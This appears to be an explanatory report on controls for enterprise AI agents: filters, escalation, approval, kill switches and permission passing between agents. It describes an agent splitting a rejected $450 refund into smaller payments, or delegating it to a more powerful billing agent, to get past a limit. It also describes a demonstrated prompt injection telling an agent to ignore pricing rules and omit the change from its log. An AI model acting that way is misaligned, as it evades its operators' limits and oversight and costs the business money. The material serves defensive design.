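A filter can miss harmful text or flag harmless text by mistake. Even a low false-alarm rate matters, because most messages to a retailer are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are abusive, and that a filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would catch 90 abusive messages and flag 495 harmless ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

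Vendors publish little about how often their filters and masking miss items or flag them wrongly. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian Model Card* names the two models Guardian uses but contains no performance figures, although ServiceNow employee Snyder writes in an FAQ that it gives measures including the false positive rate. MdKamranA describes that rate as very low but gives no number. Salesforce reports that its detection of data to mask was effective in internal tests, and adds that no model can guarantee complete accuracy. It gives no rate of missed or wrongly masked items, and when it explains why it disabled masking for agents, it doesn't say how much accuracy masking had cost them.

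Salesforce has published some test results for SFR-Guard, its family of models that detect toxic text and prompt injection. *SFR-Guard* reports an average F1 score of 83.3 out of 100 on public tests and 93 on Salesforce's private tests of about 10,000 examples, compared with 78.7 and 84.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The F1 score combines the share of harmful texts that a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A retailer therefore can't tell from an F1 of 83.3 alone whether a filter catches every harmful text but 29% of its alarms are false, or raises no false alarms but misses 29% of the harmful texts.

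The higher score may also overstate how well the models perform, since Salesforce trained them on internal data similar to its private tests. It is also unclear whether the score applies to the filter customers use. Salesforce says that only some of these models are in its products, and its description of the toxicity filter matches the older, weaker generation.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an independent comparison produced in partnership with the chip company NVIDIA, tested a range of filters on 7,232 prompts. Some of these were harmless but contained words common in dangerous requests. Some filters caught more of the harmful prompts but also blocked more of the harmless ones. The comparison included GPT-OSS-120B, but without the Virtue AI model or ServiceNow's instructions, so its results don't show how Guardian would perform.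 It also covered only user prompts, not model replies.

A company can measure some of this itself. ServiceNow recommends running Guardian in logging mode for a while before turning on blocking, which would show how many of its alarms are false. To estimate misses, someone also has to read a sample of the conversations the filter didn't flag. To check masking, the company can compare a sample of original prompts with their masked versions and run the same tasks with masking on and off.

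## Escalation, approval and stopping an agent

Limits on actions, permissions and data mostly work without anyone watching. People can also step in themselves, in three ways.

| Form | Who starts it | What happens to the work | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-over, or escalation | The customer, the agent or a scripted rule | A person takes over the conversation | An employee takes over from the agent and settles a large claim |
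| Approval | Software, before an action runs | The action waits, and the agent carries on if a person agrees | A supervisor agrees to a $260 refund, and the agent pays it |
| Halt | An administrator or a monitoring system | The agent stops, perhaps partway through a task | An administrator shuts the agent down because it keeps paying the same customer |

The retailer's rule that claims above $200 go to a member of staff could mean either a hand-over or an approval. In a hand-over, the employee issues the refund through their own user account. In an approval, the agent issues it once the employee agrees, so the agent's account needs permission to make refunds above $200.

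### How a conversation reaches a person

By default, an Agentforce agent hands the conversation to a person when the customer asks for one. According to Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff*, which covers voice agents, a classifier matches the request to a topic named "Escalation", and a hidden action then starts the automation that routes the call to staff. The classifier bypasses the topic's instructions, so the agent can't ask for an order number or open a case before the transfer.

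Makers can change a setting to let another topic escalate, and then write instructions about when it should. In one of Salesforce's examples, the agent may escalate only if the customer has given an email address. Salesforce says that makers can "enforce business rules" this way, but these limits depend on the model following its instructions. It might transfer a customer who hasn't given an address, or keep asking a customer who doesn't have one.

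Salesforce's *Customize Agent Topics*, a training unit, contradicts the claim that the agent bypasses the Escalation topic's instructions. In it, a maker rewrites the instructions so that the agent says no event planners are available and offers to create a case. The agent then does this instead of transferring the customer, without checking whether a planner is available. The two accounts may describe different versions or channels, so a company should test its own agent.

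Starting a transfer depends mostly on the instructions given to the model. Ordinary software carries out the transfer, but only after the model detects that the customer wants one. Orbe, a user of Salesforce's community forum, described an agent that asked customers whether they wanted to be transferred. The transfer worked when they typed "escalate", but nothing happened when they answered "yes" or "ok".

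Handing a conversation to a person is harder to enforce than a prohibition. Software can prevent a refund by hiding the refund action, but hiding actions can't force the model to request a transfer. In Salesforce's Agent Script, the transfer is a tool, and the model chooses when to call it. Code can make the tool unavailable, for instance outside business hours, and can move the conversation to another topic when a variable shows that approval is needed. The retailer could therefore send every claim above $200 to a topic that contains only the transfer tool. The model would still have to call the tool, but it would have no other tool to call.

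In Copilot Studio, Microsoft distinguishes between implicit and explicit triggers for transferring a conversation to a person. An implicit trigger fires when the agent detects that the customer wants to talk to a person. For an explicit trigger, the maker adds a transfer step to a topic, with a private message that gives the employee the background. According to ServiceNow's *Transferring Virtual Agent conversations to a live agent*, Virtual Agent automatically transfers a conversation after an error it can't recover from. This trigger doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but it won't catch an agent that misunderstands a customer and confidently gives the wrong answer, because that causes no error.

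ServiceNow's newer "AI specialists", which handle whole jobs such as basic IT support, are supposed to recognise what they don't know and escalate. Customers can set their own thresholds for this, a spokesperson told TechTarget in *ServiceNow touts AI governance for its Autonomous Workforce*. In the same article, Will McKeon-White, an analyst at Forrester, wondered how well companies could work out those thresholds. If a threshold depends on the model's confidence, it won't catch mistakes the model makes confidently.

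### How often agents hand over

Salesforce's Agentic Enterprise Index (2026) reports that agents escalated a steady 32% of customer service conversations, even as the number of conversations rose steeply. The data run from February 2025 to April 2026 and cover only businesses that had active agents in every month. They therefore leave out companies that tried Agentforce and gave up, perhaps because agents passed too many customers to staff.

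People take over a large share of conversations. But the figure combines customers who asked for a person with cases that the agent passed on itself, so it doesn't show how often agents escalate cases they can't handle. Salesforce also says that agents solved seven out of ten chats without human help. This is almost exactly the share that they didn't escalate, which suggests that Salesforce may count abandoned chats as solved.

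A low escalation rate isn't necessarily good. Microsoft's *Topic escalation analysis* describes the ideal as reducing escalations to raise "deflection", the share of queries the agent answers alone. A retailer could raise deflection by improving the agent or by making staff harder to reach. To tell which had happened, it would have to read a sample of the conversations the agent didn't escalate.

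### Approval before an action runs

Microsoft recommends three layers of control for agents in Copilot Studio.

| Layer | How it works | What Microsoft suggests it for | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Steps run exactly as written, without a model interpreting them | Payments, deletions and other critical or irreversible actions | The payment and the checks before it |
| Checkpointed | The planner works freely until it reaches a point where a person or a rule intervenes | Medium-risk work, such as a draft that a manager reviews, or a task up to a certain value | The decision on a claim above $200 |
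| Free | The planner composes and carries out its own plan | Questions, look-ups and simple requests | Order status and the returns policy |

Even the free layer has policies. In Microsoft's example, the AI "might know" it isn't allowed to call certain administrative tools, which would be a limit set only by instruction.

Microsoft sorts actions by the consent they need. Under this scheme, the refund agent could look up an order without confirmation, ask the customer to confirm before cancelling one, and wait for a supervisor's offline approval before paying more than $200. Makers can build these rules into an approval workflow, a trigger's logic, or a topic that the planner can't bypass.

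When makers add a tool to a ServiceNow agent, they choose whether it runs autonomously or under supervision, which means a person must approve its action before it runs. The setting applies to every use of the tool, so if the refund tool were supervised, a person would have to approve even the $60 kettle refund. The retailer could instead create two tools, an autonomous one whose code rejects refunds above $200 and a supervised one for larger refunds.

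A company can also run a whole agent as one step of an automated flow. According to ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action*, the flow's maker picks an execution mode for that step and can name a "support user" to review the agent's work. In supervised mode, the flow pauses until that person responds, so the retailer should decide who will answer when the support user is on holiday.

A mode's name can suggest more oversight than the mode provides. Microsoft's SRE Agent, a separate agent, manages cloud infrastructure. In its "Review" mode, administrators see Approve and Deny buttons only for operations on that infrastructure. The agent can still send emails and post messages without approval, unless the company using it adds other controls.

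### Approval by phone

In 2026 Salesforce added mobile approval for high-risk actions through MuleSoft, its business for connecting software systems. MuleSoft's *Announcing Trusted Agent Identity for Agent Fabric* describes agents that pause in the middle of a task for an extra check, depending on how sensitive or valuable the action is. MuleSoft bases the phone version on CIBA, a sign-in standard that lets someone approve a request on a separate device. A large refund would go through these steps:

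1. The agent sends a request to the payment system through MuleSoft's gateway, which sits between agents and the services they use.
2. The gateway reads the user's identity from the request's access token and asks the company's sign-in service for approval.
3. The sign-in service sends a notification to the user's registered phone, and the gateway keeps checking for an answer.
4. If the user approves, the gateway obtains a new token. The agent's software then repeats the request, which can now succeed.

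This is an enforced limit, because the request can't get through without the new token. But the notification goes to the user on whose behalf the agent is acting, so if a trainee starts the agent, the trainee gets the approval request on their own phone. That protects the retailer if someone has taken over the trainee's session or planted an instruction in an order, but not if the trainee is dishonest or has believed a customer's false story. To require a second person's approval, the retailer still needs a workflow that sends the request to a supervisor.

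Futurum Group's *Salesforce Stakes Out Multi-Vendor Agent Control Plane* describes mobile approval as a meaningful early signal but not proof of maturity. It adds that Salesforce hasn't shown it can enforce rules on other vendors' agents as well as it does on its own.

### One large refund split into three

Suppose a customer wants $450 back for a coffee machine. The refund action rejects the request because it exceeds the $200 limit. The model then tries to complete the refund with separate requests for $200, $200 and $50. Whether they all succeed depends on whether the limit applies to each request or to the total.

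| Request | Limit of $200 per payment | Limit of $200 per order |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Paid | Paid |
| $200 | Paid | Needs approval, since the total would be $400 |
| $50 | Paid | Needs approval, since the total would be $250 |
| Paid without approval | $450 | $200 |

The cumulative limit is much better, but the customer still gets $200 before anyone looks at a claim that should have gone to a supervisor. To prevent this, the code could look up the coffee machine's price in the order, compare the value of the whole claim with the limit, and send the claim for approval before paying anything.

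A limit per order also fails if the customer makes three claims of $150 on three orders. The retailer could add a limit per customer, for example $300 in 30 days, and a daily limit on the total the agent pays out, in case someone uses several accounts. When the agent reaches the daily limit, it should request approval rather than refuse claims, because a faulty batch of kettles could produce hundreds of honest claims in one day.

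If the customer makes claims in two chat windows at the same time, both checks might read the old total before either payment updates it. The payment system therefore has to add each refund to the total before paying it, and subtract it if the payment fails.

MuleSoft also offers approval inside the conversation, which it says ties consent to a specific user, action and moment. Consent to one refund then doesn't cover the next. But approvals can have the same weakness as payments, because a supervisor who receives three small requests an hour apart may agree to all of them unless each request shows the total so far.

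### Whether approval becomes a formality

There is limited direct evidence for the common objection that people who receive many requests stop reading them. Salesforce's index covers escalations but not approvals. The most relevant figure is the 93% approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite for one vendor's coding agent.

This figure is consistent with the objection but doesn't prove it. Suppose 70 of 1,000 requests deserve refusal. Careful reviewers would refuse those 70 and approve the other 93%. Reviewers who refused 70 requests at random would approve the same share, but they would let through about 65 of the 70 bad ones. A company can find out which kind of reviewers it has by occasionally sending them a test request that they should refuse, with no real payment behind it.

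One solution is to ask for approval less often. If the retailer pays 400 refunds a day and 20 of them are above $200, reviewing only those 20 at two minutes each takes 40 minutes. Reviewing all 400 would take more than 13 hours, so the staff would either rush or need help. Microsoft's sorting of actions and MuleSoft's risk-based checks follow this reasoning. The approach depends on choosing the right threshold, because nobody would review a mistaken refund of $190.

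A second response is to make approval requests more informative. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes guidance on accounts used by software, recommends naming the exact action, the object and the consequence. Microsoft's SRE Agent comes close in one example, where it proposes restarting a particular service and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. MuleSoft makes the message on the phone optional, and its sample text names only the two applications involved, which is not enough information to judge a refund.

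If the model writes "customer received a damaged coffee machine" in an approval request, a supervisor may approve a refund based on a story the customer made up. The request should take the price, the delivery date, any recorded return and earlier refunds directly from the retailer's database, and label the customer's explanation as a claim.

NHI Mgmt Group also advises companies to log expired approval requests and not to retry them automatically. With automatic retries, an agent could keep sending the same request until someone approved it just to stop the notifications.

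These measures should help, but they don't remove the incentive to approve quickly, particularly when a customer is waiting. APMdigest's *ServiceNow Expands AI Control Tower* reports that ServiceNow's Intelligent Approvals feature, available since May 2026, helps employees evaluate requests and handle routine decisions instantly. That could give them more time for difficult cases, or get them used to accepting whatever the software suggests. A company that relies on approval should therefore also keep its enforced limits, such as a maximum that no single supervisor can override.

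### Two kill switches

Stopping a ServiceNow agent used to be awkward. In the forum thread *How Do You Abort/Stop a Running AI Agent*, a user wanted to cancel agents during testing. Another participant said the December 2025 release had an "End flow" button and called a way to end runs "a big customer ask". The first user installed that release but couldn't find the button.

ServiceNow now uses the name "kill switch" for two different controls. The first, in the settings for its agents, detects automatic triggers that keep starting an agent on the same records. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a daily check that by default looks for at least 25 records on which a trigger has fired too often, where the limit is five times in 24 hours. In "enforce" mode, the software sends warnings on the first two days and turns off the trigger on the third. In the default mode,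 it only sends warnings. ServiceNow lists "Trigger inactive" in the third email's subject line, even though the trigger keeps running in the default mode.

This control could be too slow for the retailer. If a faulty trigger started the refund agent six times a day on each of 30 orders, the agent would run 540 times in three days. If it paid $60 each time, the retailer would lose $32,400 before enforce mode turned off the trigger. With 20 such orders, the kill switch wouldn't activate at all. ServiceNow designed it mainly to prevent customers from paying for useless runs. It counts how often triggers fire, not how much the agent spends, so the retailer would still need a cumulative limit on refunds.

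The second kill switch is part of AI Control Tower, ServiceNow's central inventory of AI systems. *Your company’s AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a May 2026 demonstration by Amit Zavery, ServiceNow's president. An agent received a planted instruction to ignore pricing rules, charge $1 for shipping and leave the change out of the log. Zavery pressed one button, which revoked the agent's permissions, traced what it had done and opened a security incident.

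ServiceNow presented this as a way to stop any agent anywhere in a company. The Letter Two (2026) reported that general availability was planned for August. ServiceNow's *AI Control Tower release notes* describe a version that can deactivate and reinstate ServiceNow's own agents and those on two Amazon services, with limited support for Google's Vertex AI. The notes don't list Agentforce or Copilot Studio, so a retailer with agents on those platforms shouldn't assume the button will stop them.

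Bill McDermott, ServiceNow's chief executive, introduced the kill switch with the story of a nine-second database deletion like the one at PocketOS, but hardly anyone could notice such a deletion and press a button in time. ServiceNow says that AI Control Tower can also detect an agent exceeding its permissions and shut it down in real time, but that wouldn't help if the agent had permission to delete the database. Requiring approval for the deletion would be more dependable.

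### Work left half done

AI Control Tower can revoke an agent's access through Okta, a company that manages sign-ins. Okta says its own kill switch for agents is manual, so an administrator has to disable the agent's record, its linked application and its authorization server. The agent then can't get new access tokens, but its existing tokens keep working until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them separately.

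Even stopping an agent completely doesn't undo what it has already done. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, points out that requests the agent has already sent and changes already on their way to a database will still finish. Any other agents it started may also have their own sessions and tokens.

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer, marks the order as refunded and then sends a confirmation. If an administrator stops it just after it sends the payment request, the customer gets the money but the order isn't marked as refunded. When the customer writes again to ask what happened, an employee or the restarted agent could pay a second time.

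The retailer can prevent this by giving each claim a unique number and having the payment system reject any claim whose number matches one it has already paid. The retailer could also put the payment and the order update in one fixed flow that finishes even if the agent stops. Before turning the agent back on, someone should compare its unfinished cases with the payment records. ServiceNow's execution plan records, which list an agent's tasks, messages and tool calls, could help find the unfinished cases.

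## Whether limits survive when one agent calls another

The retailer's refund agent can pay at most $200. Suppose the finance department has a billing agent that can pay up to $5,000, and the retailer lets the refund agent send it questions about invoices. A customer requests a $450 refund on a coffee machine. The refund action rejects the amount, so the model passes the request to the billing agent, which pays the $450. Neither agent has broken its own limits, but the customer has received more than the refund agent was meant to pay.

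To keep its $200 limit under this kind of delegation, the retailer needs to ensure that a called agent can never do more for a request than the calling agent could. The billing agent can still pay $5,000 when a finance employee asks, but when the request comes from the refund agent, the billing agent must be able to perform only operations that the refund agent could also perform.

### The confused deputy

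The computer scientist Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988, using a case from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, had permission to write in a system directory because it stored usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A user with no access to those records told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

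Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It worked for both Tymshare and the user, and the operating system couldn't tell whose authority the compiler was using when it wrote to a file. Hardy proposed that users give the compiler permission to write to a file along with the file's name. A user who lacked that permission couldn't pass it on.

The billing agent is in the compiler's position, since it uses the finance department's authority to carry out a customer's request. Agents also make such cases harder to find in advance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that conventional software fixes in its code which program calls which, whereas agents decide this while running.

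### ServiceNow's six-step check

On ServiceNow, a workflow can start an agent, and the agent can use tools. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* gives six checks, which run in this order:

1. The workflow's access list. The software compares it with the user's roles.
2. The workflow's role mask. This removes any of the user's roles that aren't on the workflow's approved list.
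3. The agent's access list. The software compares it with the roles left after the workflow's mask, so a user can fail here despite having the right role.
4. The agent's role mask. This removes any remaining roles that aren't on the agent's approved list.
5. The tool's access list, if it has one. The software compares it with the agent's remaining roles.
6. The tool's role mask. Only skills, ServiceNow's packaged AI functions, can have one.

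The roles available at each level follow from this rule:

- Under a dynamic user, they are the roles from the level above, intersected with this level's approved list.
- Under an AI user, they are the roles of that account, whatever the level above had.

Suppose a user holds roles A, B, C and D.

| Level | Setting | Roles available |
|---|---|---|
| User | | A, B, C, D |
| Workflow | Dynamic user, approved list A, B, C | A, B, C |
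| Agent, first version | Dynamic user, approved list B, C, E | B, C |
| Agent, second version | AI user with roles B, E, F | B, E, F |

In the first version, E is on the agent's approved list, but the agent doesn't get it because the workflow didn't have it. An intersection can only keep or remove roles, so a chain made up entirely of dynamic users never gains one, however many levels it has.

In the second version, the agent loses C and gains E and F, which the user never had. The new roles also pass to the levels below. ServiceNow says skills and other tools always run as dynamic users, but "dynamic" here means using the same identity as the level above. A skill with an approved list of C and E would run with E in the second version, even though the person who started the workflow doesn't have that role.

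Running a workflow as an AI user can also weaken the access lists, because the software then compares the agent's access list with that account's roles instead of the person's. A trainee who isn't allowed to start the payroll agent directly could therefore reach it through a workflow whose account is allowed. To prevent this, the retailer has to restrict access to the workflow itself, where the software still checks the trainee's own roles.

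Companies sometimes want the called agent to have more permissions. Employees usually can't reset passwords themselves, so in ServiceNow's password-reset example, an agent with only the employee's roles would fail at the last step. An AI user with the right role lets it succeed. Applied strictly, the property would forbid this useful service. The exception is fairly safe if the account has only that one role and the tool resets only the password of the employee whose identity the system has verified. It is much less safe if the tool accepts any username the calling agent supplies.

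In November 2025, researchers at the security company AppOmni showed that ServiceNow's default settings let a weaker agent enlist a stronger one, as TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports. ServiceNow said the system works as intended and declined to change it, but updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. The AI Agent Index classifies the finding as risk research, not an incident. Recommended precautions include requiring approval for powerful agents' actions and separating agents by team. Role masking also restricts what an enlisted agent can do, but only if that agent runs as a dynamic user.

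### Child and connected agents in Copilot Studio

A Copilot Studio agent can call two kinds of agent. A child agent is part of the main agent and shares its context. A connected agent is separate, with its own orchestration, tools and knowledge. If the retailer built billing as a child agent, the refund tool would still be one of the main agent's tools, and an administrator could review everything in one place. A connected billing agent would have its own tools and might have different permissions.

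Microsoft warns makers that a connected agent may have access that the calling agent lacks. In its example, only the connected agent is allowed to delete records. Microsoft advises makers to avoid the call if it might lead to a deletion without proper approval, and to treat any call to a connected agent like any other powerful action. This leaves makers to enforce the calling agent's limits. Unlike ServiceNow, which does so for dynamic users, Microsoft's platform doesn't restrict the call to permissions that both agents have.

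According to Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent*, any agent can by default connect to another published agent in the same environment if its maker owns the other agent or someone has shared it with them. The retailer can turn this off in the billing agent's settings.

The calling agent can also gain abilities after the connection is made. It always uses the latest published version of the connected agent, but its copy of that agent's description doesn't update automatically. If the finance team adds a tool for cancelling invoices to its agent and publishes the change, the refund agent will be able to request cancellations. The refund agent's maker will still see the old description, which doesn't mention them.

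Makers can also pass named values to a connected agent. In one of Microsoft's examples, the calling agent sends an HR agent an email address and gets back the person's role. The HR agent's maker has to tick a box that lets an outside source set the value. If the calling agent's model takes the address from the conversation, a trainee could type the finance director's address and get the director's role back. The trainee would then get anything that depends on that role, such as a higher refund limit, so the address should come from the user's sign-in.

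### Connected agents in Agentforce

Salesforce made its multi-agent orchestration generally available on 15 June 2026, according to Tekunda's *Multi-Agent Orchestration on Salesforce*. A "Super Agent" talks to the customer and calls specialised agents, which do their part and return a result. Salesforce's *What Is Multi-Agent Orchestration* advises using no more than seven specialised agents and never letting them call other agents. When the agents belong to separate Salesforce installations, Salesforce enforces a one-level limit on calls, according to *How to Choose Your Agentforce Interoperability Architecture* by Anand, Basi and colleagues.

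Connections are much easier to check when only one agent can call the others. With one calling agent and seven called agents, the retailer has seven pairs to review. If all eight agents could call one another, it would have 56.

Salesforce also restricts which types of agent can call each other. An agent for employees can call another employee agent or a customer service agent, but a customer service agent can call only other customer service agents. A customer in the public chat therefore can't reach an employee agent through the refund agent. If the retailer built the billing agent as a customer service agent too, the restriction doesn't stop the refund agent from calling it.

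An employee agent runs as the logged-in employee, but a service agent requires its own user account. If an employee agent calls a service agent and the service agent uses that account, a trainee's request would run with permissions the trainee may not have, as with an AI user on ServiceNow. Salesforce's guide lists the allowed pairings but not whose permissions apply. A company can find out by having a trainee ask for a record that only the service account can open.

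Salesforce's *How to Set Up a Super Agent with Connected Subagents* recommends keeping content rules, identity checks and hand-over to staff in the Super Agent, so that each called agent doesn't need its own. This keeps the rules consistent, but it only protects requests that go through the Super Agent. If the billing agent relies on the Super Agent to verify customers, and the retailer later puts the billing agent on its website as well, customers who use it there won't be verified, so the action that pays the refund should itself require proof of verification.

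Choosing which agent to call is unreliable. In the guide's example of a food delivery service, routing by the agents' descriptions worked about 80% of the time. A customer who demanded a refund after waiting too long would go to the billing agent because of the word "refund". The builder added a scripted rule that looks up the order and calls the logistics agent if the delivery is still in progress.

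### Agent Broker and the user's identity

MuleSoft's Agent Broker coordinates agents from several vendors. In its original version, a language model decided every step. In April 2026, Salesforce announced a beta version of "guided determinism", with general availability planned for June. It lets developers use a form of Agent Script to set some hand-offs between agents in code and leave the reasoning in between to a model. MuleSoft reports that in internal benchmarks this cut model calls by more than 30% and total response time by more than half.

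In one of MuleSoft's examples, a support broker sends every high-severity ticket, such as one about unauthorised login attempts, to the on-call team. In another, a model reads a customer's service history and classifies a suspected fraud, and code then sends the case to the specialist for that type. Each type has a fixed route, so a misclassified case will always go to the wrong specialist. Fixed hand-offs also determine only which agent receives the work. If the script had no route from the refund agent to the billing agent, the refund agent would be unable to call it, but where the route exists, the script doesn't limit what the billing agent can do.

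Whether an agent's limits survive when it calls another agent depends on the credentials sent with the call. Salesforce explains that an agent usually calls other agents and services with its own credentials, so the user's identity is "lost by default". The called service then can't determine whose records to return. In a related arrangement, an agent signs in as itself and merely states which user it is acting for. HKU SPACE's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* calls this "the textbook confused deputy". Anyone who takes over that agent can act as any user.

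MuleSoft's gateway, which the broker's calls pass through, offers three alternatives. Salesforce illustrates them with Finport, a fictional investment app:

- When a user asks to see their portfolio, the gateway exchanges the user's access token for a new one that is valid only for the next agent. It does the same at every later call, so each service knows who the user is and can apply that person's permissions.
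- When a user asks about market trends, the gateway uses the broker's own credentials. The data is public, so sending the user's identity would only create another token that someone could steal.
- When a user asks to transfer $5,000 to an outside bank, the bank doesn't recognise Finport's tokens. The gateway pauses the task and has the user sign in to the bank directly. The agents never handle the password.

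Exchanging the token keeps the user's limits in place as long as the final service checks what the user is allowed to do. The gateway enforces the exchange, and the agents contain no sign-in code that a model could misuse. But an administrator chooses the authentication method for each route. If they chose the broker's own credentials for the portfolio route, the portfolio agent would have to reject every request or show the data without identifying the user.

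The loss of identity also affects MuleSoft's approval by phone. If a call carries only an agent's credentials, there is no user to ask.

### Calls between vendors

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, lets agents from different companies exchange tasks in a common format. Microsoft has announced that A2A is generally available in Copilot Studio, while Salesforce's *Scaling Beyond One Agent?* describes Agentforce's calls to other vendors' A2A agents as still in pilot.

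A ServiceNow role has no meaning in Salesforce, so there is no common set of permissions to intersect. Zhou and Zhang describe A2A as standardising how agents prove their identity, along with "coarse-grained scopes". A scope is a label on a token, such as "billing", that defines what the token's holder may access. A billing scope would let the refund agent into the billing system but would not limit this request to one order and at most $200.

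AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) identifies further gaps in version 1.0.1 of the A2A protocol. A task doesn't include a statement of its purpose, so the called agent's software can't check the agent's actions against it. The specification leaves much of authorisation to each company, and some parts needed for a complete approval process across agents don't exist yet. AGNTCY's own access control so far enforces only standing authority, which an agent has all the time, and not authority tied to a single task.

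Anand and colleagues list trust and privacy among the drawbacks of working with other vendors' agents. They suggest using A2A only when the other system has to do some of the reasoning, and treating that system as a tool otherwise. For a refund, a tool would be easier to limit because it could accept only an order number and an amount, while an agent accepts any request written in words.

### Topic limits, approvals and data rules

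The other limits mostly belong to an agent or a tool and don't follow the request.

| Called agent | Topic limits | Approval settings | Data rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow agent | Its own instructions apply | Set on each of its tools | The company's masking settings cover both agents |
| Copilot Studio child agent | Shares the main agent's topics | Those of the main agent's tools | Shares the main agent's context |
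| Copilot Studio connected agent | Its own | Its own, so the caller's confirmation questions don't apply | Conversation history passes by default |
| Agentforce connected agent | Its own, plus any checks the Super Agent makes before and after the call | Its own | The Super Agent passes on details such as an order number |
| Agent called through Agent Broker | Its own | Its own, plus any approval the gateway requires | The gateway's policies apply to the call |
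| Another vendor's agent, over A2A | Its own | Its own | The other vendor's |

Topic limits don't carry over to a called agent because they are text in the calling agent's prompt, and the called agent has a different prompt. For example, the billing agent won't receive the rule about parcels in transit unless the refund agent's model includes it in the request. Microsoft recommends repeating important rules in this way, and its guide tells makers to write "Return your findings only" into every delegated task. It also recommends words like "never", because the platform's own instructions are strongly worded and can override polite ones. A repeated rule is still only an instructed limit, and it depends on one model repeating it and another following it.

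If the conversation history passes to the billing agent, it includes the customer's address and any instructions an attacker has planted in the chat. If the maker turns off history sharing, the billing agent receives only the explicit task, perhaps "Refund $450, damage confirmed", and can't tell that the only evidence of damage was the customer's word. The retailer can avoid relying on either the history or the task description by having the billing agent's refund action look up the damage report.

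Promises about data retention don't cover data sent to another vendor's agent either. If the refund agent sends Ana Silva's address to another company's agent, Salesforce's agreement with its model provider doesn't cover the other company's copy. The retailer has to check that company's terms before connecting the agents, or leave the address out.

### Tokens that agents can only narrow

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching the limits to the request itself. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind most "sign in with" buttons. The design uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires.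 A service or another agent can verify all three before it acts.

South and colleagues consider limits written in natural language too unreliable to use on their own, since a phrase like "sensitive data" means different things in different contexts. They suggest having a language model translate the user's wishes into formal rules, which the user then reviews. For example, a user might allow access to all of a project's folders except the financial ones, and the model would list the permitted and forbidden folders. Ordinary software can enforce that list even if someone deceives the agent. Formal rules work less well for open-ended tasks, and the researchers did not test how accurately models translate users' wishes, leaving that to future work.

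The design suits an assistant that acts for its user better than it suits the refund agent. A customer can authorise an agent to read their orders, but only the retailer can authorise it to pay out the retailer's money.

Later work deals with longer chains of agents. Zhou and Zhang's survey describes CAPMAS, a system built on macaroons, a type of token that each holder can restrict further but never widen. The issuer creates the first signature from a secret key and the token's text. An agent that adds a restriction computes a new signature from the old one:

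```
s0 = H(secret key, "refunds on order 1042")
s1 = H(s0, "at most $200")
```

H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The refund agent passes on both pieces of text but only the latest signature, s1. The billing agent can add another restriction by computing s2 from s1, but it can't remove the $200 limit because it would need s0. When the billing agent requests a payment, the payment system uses the secret key to recompute the chain. It refuses a request for $450 because that exceeds the limit. This is close to Hardy's remedy, because the request includes the permission.

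The limit works only if the billing agent has to use the token. If the agent can also pay from its own account, its model could use that account and bypass the limit. The retailer therefore needs software that automatically attaches the token to everything the billing agent does for the refund agent.

A token whose permissions can only be narrowed also doesn't track how much has already been paid. The refund agent could give copies to two agents, and each could pay $200 on the same order. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that track shared budgets and past actions to prevent this. The retailer's cumulative limit would also work if the payment system enforced it, because it would then apply to requests from any agent.

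Withdrawing permission is also difficult, because a called agent can carry on after the calling agent has stopped or changed its plan. VERA, a system also covered in the survey, records who authorised whom as a network and lets a company remove a single link. For instance, the retailer could stop the refund agent from using the billing agent while still letting finance employees use it.

Some of this work has reached products and draft standards. Auth0, which sells sign-in software, issues tokens that name the user, the agent acting for them and the application that started the chain. The names make a payment traceable, but naming the agent doesn't limit what it can do. *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would require the user's explicit consent before a server issues a token for an agent's operation, and would include the policy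 in a form that software can enforce.

### Who checks the result

Even if every permission passes correctly from one agent to the next, a team of agents can produce a result that a single agent would have rejected. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 invented patient records, and their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

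Each team had a project manager and eight programmers. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers couldn't contact one another. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught among 100 new patients.

| Claude model | Team's safety score compared with a single agent's |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
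| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | About 5 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 point lower |

The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent, or from how the same team did on another task.

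Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. Agents in teams less often tested the complete program, less often discovered that it was missing patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they did. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

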